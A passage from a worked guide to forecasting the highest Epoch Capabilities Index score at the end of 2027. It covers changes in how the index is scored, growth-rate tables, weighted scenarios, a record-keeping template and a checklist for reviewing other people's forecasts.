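Because the program fits all the results together, new results can change the scores of old models. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives GPT-6 Astra 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 164. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that by 23 October Fable 5.1 had 166, behind GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which were tied for first. Fable 5.1 was still the same model, but its score had risen by two points, equal to about seven weeks of normal progress at the frontier.

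By November Epoch AI had also switched to a Bayesian model, which combines the test results with prior assumptions about plausible values. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, argues that the switch gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models. But Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, describes this weakness, which matters more as models improve.

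The S-shaped curve never reaches 100%, so a perfect score would imply infinite ability, and the analyst has to replace it with a slightly lower one. On the invented benchmark, replacing 100% with 99% implies an ability of 183, while replacing it with 99.9% implies 195. Other benchmarks reduce the effect in the real index, but the choice of replacement matters most for the top models because they get the most perfect scores.

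### Writing the question down

Manifold's market on the highest score in 2026 has one way to handle such changes. It uses Epoch AI's official scores at the end of the year, but the person who settles the market has broad discretion to adjust them, or declare the result ambiguous, if their meaning has changed.

The head of department can do better by fixing the scale in advance. If a later edition gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of c, GPT-5 a score of g and the top model a score of s, she converts the top score with this formula:

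converted score = 130 + 20 × (s − c) / (g − c)

If a new edition puts the three models at 100, 130 and 180, the converted top score is 130 + 20 × 80/30 = 183. The formula corrects for a change of units but not for a change in which benchmarks count. It also magnifies small errors. If the estimated gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 grew by 5%, a converted score of 184 would fall by between two and three points.

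She therefore asks, "What is the highest general ECI score that Epoch AI reports for any model on 31 December 2027, converted to the scale on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 130 and GPT-5 is 150?" Her first guess, before looking anything up, is 180.

### Collecting the forecasts

Epoch AI's September figure for GPT-6 Astra, then the top model, was 167. She starts from this figure because, like the other scores and forecasts on her list, it predates the Bayesian switch. Epoch AI reports growth of 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out. An earlier analysis estimated about 15.

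She can check the rate by comparing record-setting models from Epoch AI's published tables.

| From | To | Points gained | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini, September 2024 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 17.4 | 14.7 |
| o1, December 2024 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 11.3 | 12.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 22.4 | 15.7 |
| o3, April 2025 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 19.9 | 14.4 |
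| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 13.0 | 16.4 |

The rate stays between 12 and 16 points a year whichever models she picks. But the periods those models cover overlap and all fall within the same two years, so they can't show how often the rate changes. It has changed before, in April 2024, when growth sped up by 90%.

The other forecasts are for the end of 2026. In January, Ajeya Cotra forecast a top score of 169 in Planned Obsolescence. The top score was then 154 and had been rising by 15.5 points a year, so her forecast is roughly what another year of the same growth would produce.

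The AI Digest survey for 2026 asked the same question and closed on 25 January. According to the AI Futures Project, its organisers compute the aggregate as the median of the respondents' medians. That aggregate should have its own line on the list, but it doesn't account for models released since January. Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* copies the survey's question and stays open for trading, so its forecast can reflect newer evidence, though it had only about 28 traders in April.

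| Highest score in 2026 | 25 March | 19 April |
|---|---|---|
| Below 165 | 17% | 10% |
| 165–170 | 21% | 18% |
| 170–175 | 29% | 28% |
| 175–180 | 19% | 26% |
| 180 or more | 14% | 19% |

(The percentages don't add up to exactly 100.) In the April column, about 28% lies below 170, so the median is four-fifths of the way through the next band, at about 174. The same calculation for Manifold's March prices gives 172.

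### How the forecasts for 2026 are doing

Four months of trend growth from early September would take the record from 167 to about 172 by the end of December. Neither Cotra's forecast nor Manifold's April median looks bad so far. Cotra's will have been closer if the record ends the year at 171 or lower, and Manifold's if it ends at 172 or higher.

Cotra made several other forecasts for the end of 2026, some with a range from her 20th to her 80th percentile. Such a range should contain the result 60% of the time.

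| Measure | Cotra's median | Range | Reading during 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI, top score | 169 | None given | 167 in September |
| METR's 50% time horizon | 24 hours | 15 to about 40 hours | At least 16 hours in May |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $110 billion | $60–300 billion | $105 billion in August, without xAI |

Revenue had almost reached her median with four months to go, so it will probably finish above the median but well within her range. When she reviewed her 2025 forecasts, she found that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue. Her 2026 benchmark forecast does not need correcting yet.

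### From the trend to an estimate

From early September 2026 to the end of 2027 is 16 months. At 14 points a year, the top score would rise from 167 to just under 186, and at 15 points a year it would reach 187. The midpoint is about 186.

The interval has to cover errors in both the growth rate and the scoring. If the growth rate is typically off by 2 points a year, the error over 16 months is 2.7 points. The scoring error is perhaps 3 points, since Epoch AI's 90% interval for Gemini 3 Pro ran from 151.5 to 158.4 and scores change between editions. If the two errors are independent, they combine to √(2.7² + 3²) = 4.0 points. On a bell curve, 80% of the probability lies within 1.28 standard deviations of the middle, so the 80% interval is 186 ± 5, or 181 to 191.

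Adding a year of growth to Cotra's 169 and Manifold's 174 gives 183.5 and 188.5. These average 186, so she leaves the median unchanged. She would have given them little weight anyway, because Cotra's forecast extends the same trend and both predate the September reading.

The trend line also runs slightly ahead of the standing record, because it passes through the scores of record-setting models on their release dates, while the record stays flat between releases. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 held the record for about a year and that the next-longest lead, o1's, lasted a little over three months. On 31 December 2027 the record will probably be a month or two old, and Epoch AI may not yet have four benchmark results for a model released that month. So she subtracts 2 points, which leaves 184.

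Progress on the index could also be much slower than the trend. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hopes publishing a measure of the company's training progress will help "future pacing efforts", and that Sam Altman hopes the companies can agree on common limits. A six-month pause at all the leading companies would put the index about 7 points below the trend. Companies could have the same effect by keeping their best models private for six months, since Epoch AI can't score a model without results. Benchmarks that top models have nearly maxed out could also hide progress. Her slower case is centered on 177, which is about where the record would end up if growth returned to its pace before April 2024, around 8 points a year.

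Progress could also be faster. According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, METR estimated in November that AI had sped up Anthropic's research about 1.9 times, or possibly up to 3 times. If the index grew 1.9 times as fast from the start of 2027, it would gain an extra 13 points that year and reach 197.

Pachocki's measure, perplexity, tracks how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. It barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved a great deal by GPT-6.2, and OpenAI's next internal model is better still. (The researcher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is partly an artifact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that it tested on little text.)

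The public index has accelerated much less than METR's estimate would suggest. From Gemini 3 Pro to GPT-6 Astra it grew by 16 points a year, only slightly above trend, so she treats 197 as a separate case and not as her main forecast.

She gives the trend 50% and the slower and faster cases 25% each. These weights are judgments, and nobody has a track record that would settle them. With the same standard deviation of 4 in each case, and Φ for the share of a standard bell curve below a given point, the probability that the final score is at most x is:

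0.25 × Φ((x − 177)/4) + 0.5 × Φ((x − 184)/4) + 0.25 × Φ((x − 197)/4)

A spreadsheet can find the values of x at which this equals 10%, 50% and 90%. They are 176, 184 and 198.

| Evidence added | Median | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First guess | 180 | – |
| Epoch AI's trend, from 167 in September 2026 | 186 | 181–191 |
| Cotra's and Manifold's forecasts, plus a year of growth | 186 | 181–191 |
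| Age of the record and delays in scoring | 184 | 179–189 |
| Pauses, unreleased models and easy benchmarks | 183 | 175–188 |
| AI-assisted research | 184 | 176–198 |

The last two adjustments nearly cancel in the median but double the width of the interval. Moving ten percentage points of weight between the slower and faster cases shifts the median by less than 2 points, so the exact weights aren't worth much of her time.

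A rise from 167 to 184 is 17 points, which at five points per doubling would make METR's time horizon about eleven times longer. The trend of 14 to 15 points a year implies a doubling about every four months, close to the 131 days METR measured since 2023. The two trends are consistent, but METR's tasks and Epoch AI's benchmarks both favor work that a program can grade. The best model overall also may not be the best at programming. In Lee's figures, GPT-6 Astra leads overall but scores 164 on software benchmarks, compared with 167 for Fable 5.1.

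### The record to keep

In a year she won't remember why she chose 25%, and if she was wrong she will want to know which step caused the error. The record therefore has to be complete enough for a colleague to redo the calculation.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Highest general ECI score reported for any model on 31 December 2027, with the conversion formula |
| Estimate | Median 184, 80% interval 176–198, made in November 2026 from models released by October |
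| Sources | GPT-6 Astra's score (September 2026); Epoch AI's trend (copy of 2 September 2026); Cotra (January 2026); Manifold (19 April 2026); METR on Anthropic (November 2026) |
| Weights | Trend 50%, slower 25%, faster 25%; Cotra and Manifold used only as a check |
| Reasons | One sentence for each row of the table of adjustments |
| Would lower it | A pause of three months or more at two leading companies, or no new record for four months: slower case to 50%, faster case to 15%, median 181 |
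| Would raise it | Two records in a row that each add five points within three months: faster case to 50%, slower case to 10%, median 190 |
| Next review | 1 March 2027, or when Epoch AI scores a new top model |

She should write the two "would" rows before the news arrives, because afterwards she could easily decide that her estimate already accounted for a pause or that a jump was a fluke. When she revises the estimate, she adds a dated row and keeps the old one, so that anyone can score the old estimate and see whether her revisions keep moving in the same direction.

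### Updating after a new model

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), nearly ten weeks after GPT-6 Astra. If the trend holds, it should score about 3 points higher. She writes down an 80% interval of −1 to 7 points for the gain.

She then subtracts one model's score from the other's, taking both from the same edition of the index. If she compared Fable 5.2's score under the Bayesian method with Astra's 167 under the old one, the difference would reflect the change of method as well as progress.

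The long-range estimate should move only by the part of the surprise that will carry over to later models. Part of any unexpected score is luck or scoring error, which won't. If these account for about half of the variance in her short-range forecast, she should move the 2027 median by about half of the surprise.

| Gain over GPT-6 Astra | Surprise | Surprise as a share of the interval's half-width | New median for 2027 |
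|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | −3 | 0.75 | 182.5 |
| 3 points | 0 | 0 | 184 |
| 6 points | +3 | 0.75 | 185.5 |
| 11 points | +8 | 2 | 188 |

The 0-point and 6-point gains are both inside her interval, so either would justify only small changes to her estimate. If her interval was sound, a surprise as large as an 11-point gain, in either direction, should happen about once in a hundred times. After a gain that large, she should first check whether Epoch AI has changed its benchmarks or its treatment of perfect scores. If it hasn't, her interval was probably too narrow, and she should move the median, widen the interval and give more weight to the faster case.

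A score on a different index can't replace a missing ECI score. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra 5 points above GPT-6 Astra and behind only Fable 5.2. But the Intelligence Index uses a different scale from the ECI, and the two give different results for older models. Artificial Analysis has Opus 5.5 about two points ahead of GPT-6 Astra, while Epoch AI had them level in October. The Intelligence Index result makes a new ECI record more likely but doesn't indicate its size.

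### Checking someone else's estimate

A reader can find most faults in a forecast without knowing much about AI. In the same post, for example, Cotra calls her revenue forecast of $110 billion a fivefold increase on $30.5 billion, but it is a 3.6-fold increase. A fivefold increase would give about $153 billion, and the reader can't tell whether she meant the multiple or the total.

She also found that she had misread the previous year's question as asking for total revenue for the year, when it asked for December's revenue times twelve. According to Epoch AI, 22 of the 33 respondents who explained their revenue forecasts in that survey didn't make clear which of the two they meant. Some respondents based their SWE-bench Verified forecasts on a best score of 55% when the best was already 72%. Others predicted scores on RE-Bench, the set of machine-learning problems, above 1.82, which is the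 average of the maximum scores on its seven tasks.

Someone reviewing an estimate can work through these checks in order, since a fault near the top can make the later ones pointless.

| Check | Sign of a fault |
|---|---|
| The question has one meaning | Two careful readers would settle it differently, or the forecaster's reasons fit another quantity |
| The starting figure is current | A newer model had already beaten it on the day of the forecast |
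| The figures share a definition and an edition | A model's score changes between two rows although nobody retested it |
| The arithmetic works | The starting figure times the stated growth doesn't give the forecast |
| The forecast is possible | It exceeds the benchmark's maximum, or needs more chips than will exist |
| The trend doesn't depend on a convenient window | Starting from a different model moves the result outside the stated interval |
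| The sources are separate | Deleting one dataset would change most of the entries |
| The adjustments go both ways | Every one moves the result towards what the forecaster already believed |
| The interval is honest | It is narrower than the errors in the forecaster's earlier predictions |
| The reasons can be tested | They mention "previous trends" without a rate, a period or a source |
| The forecaster can be wrong | No listed result would change the estimate, or earlier versions have disappeared |
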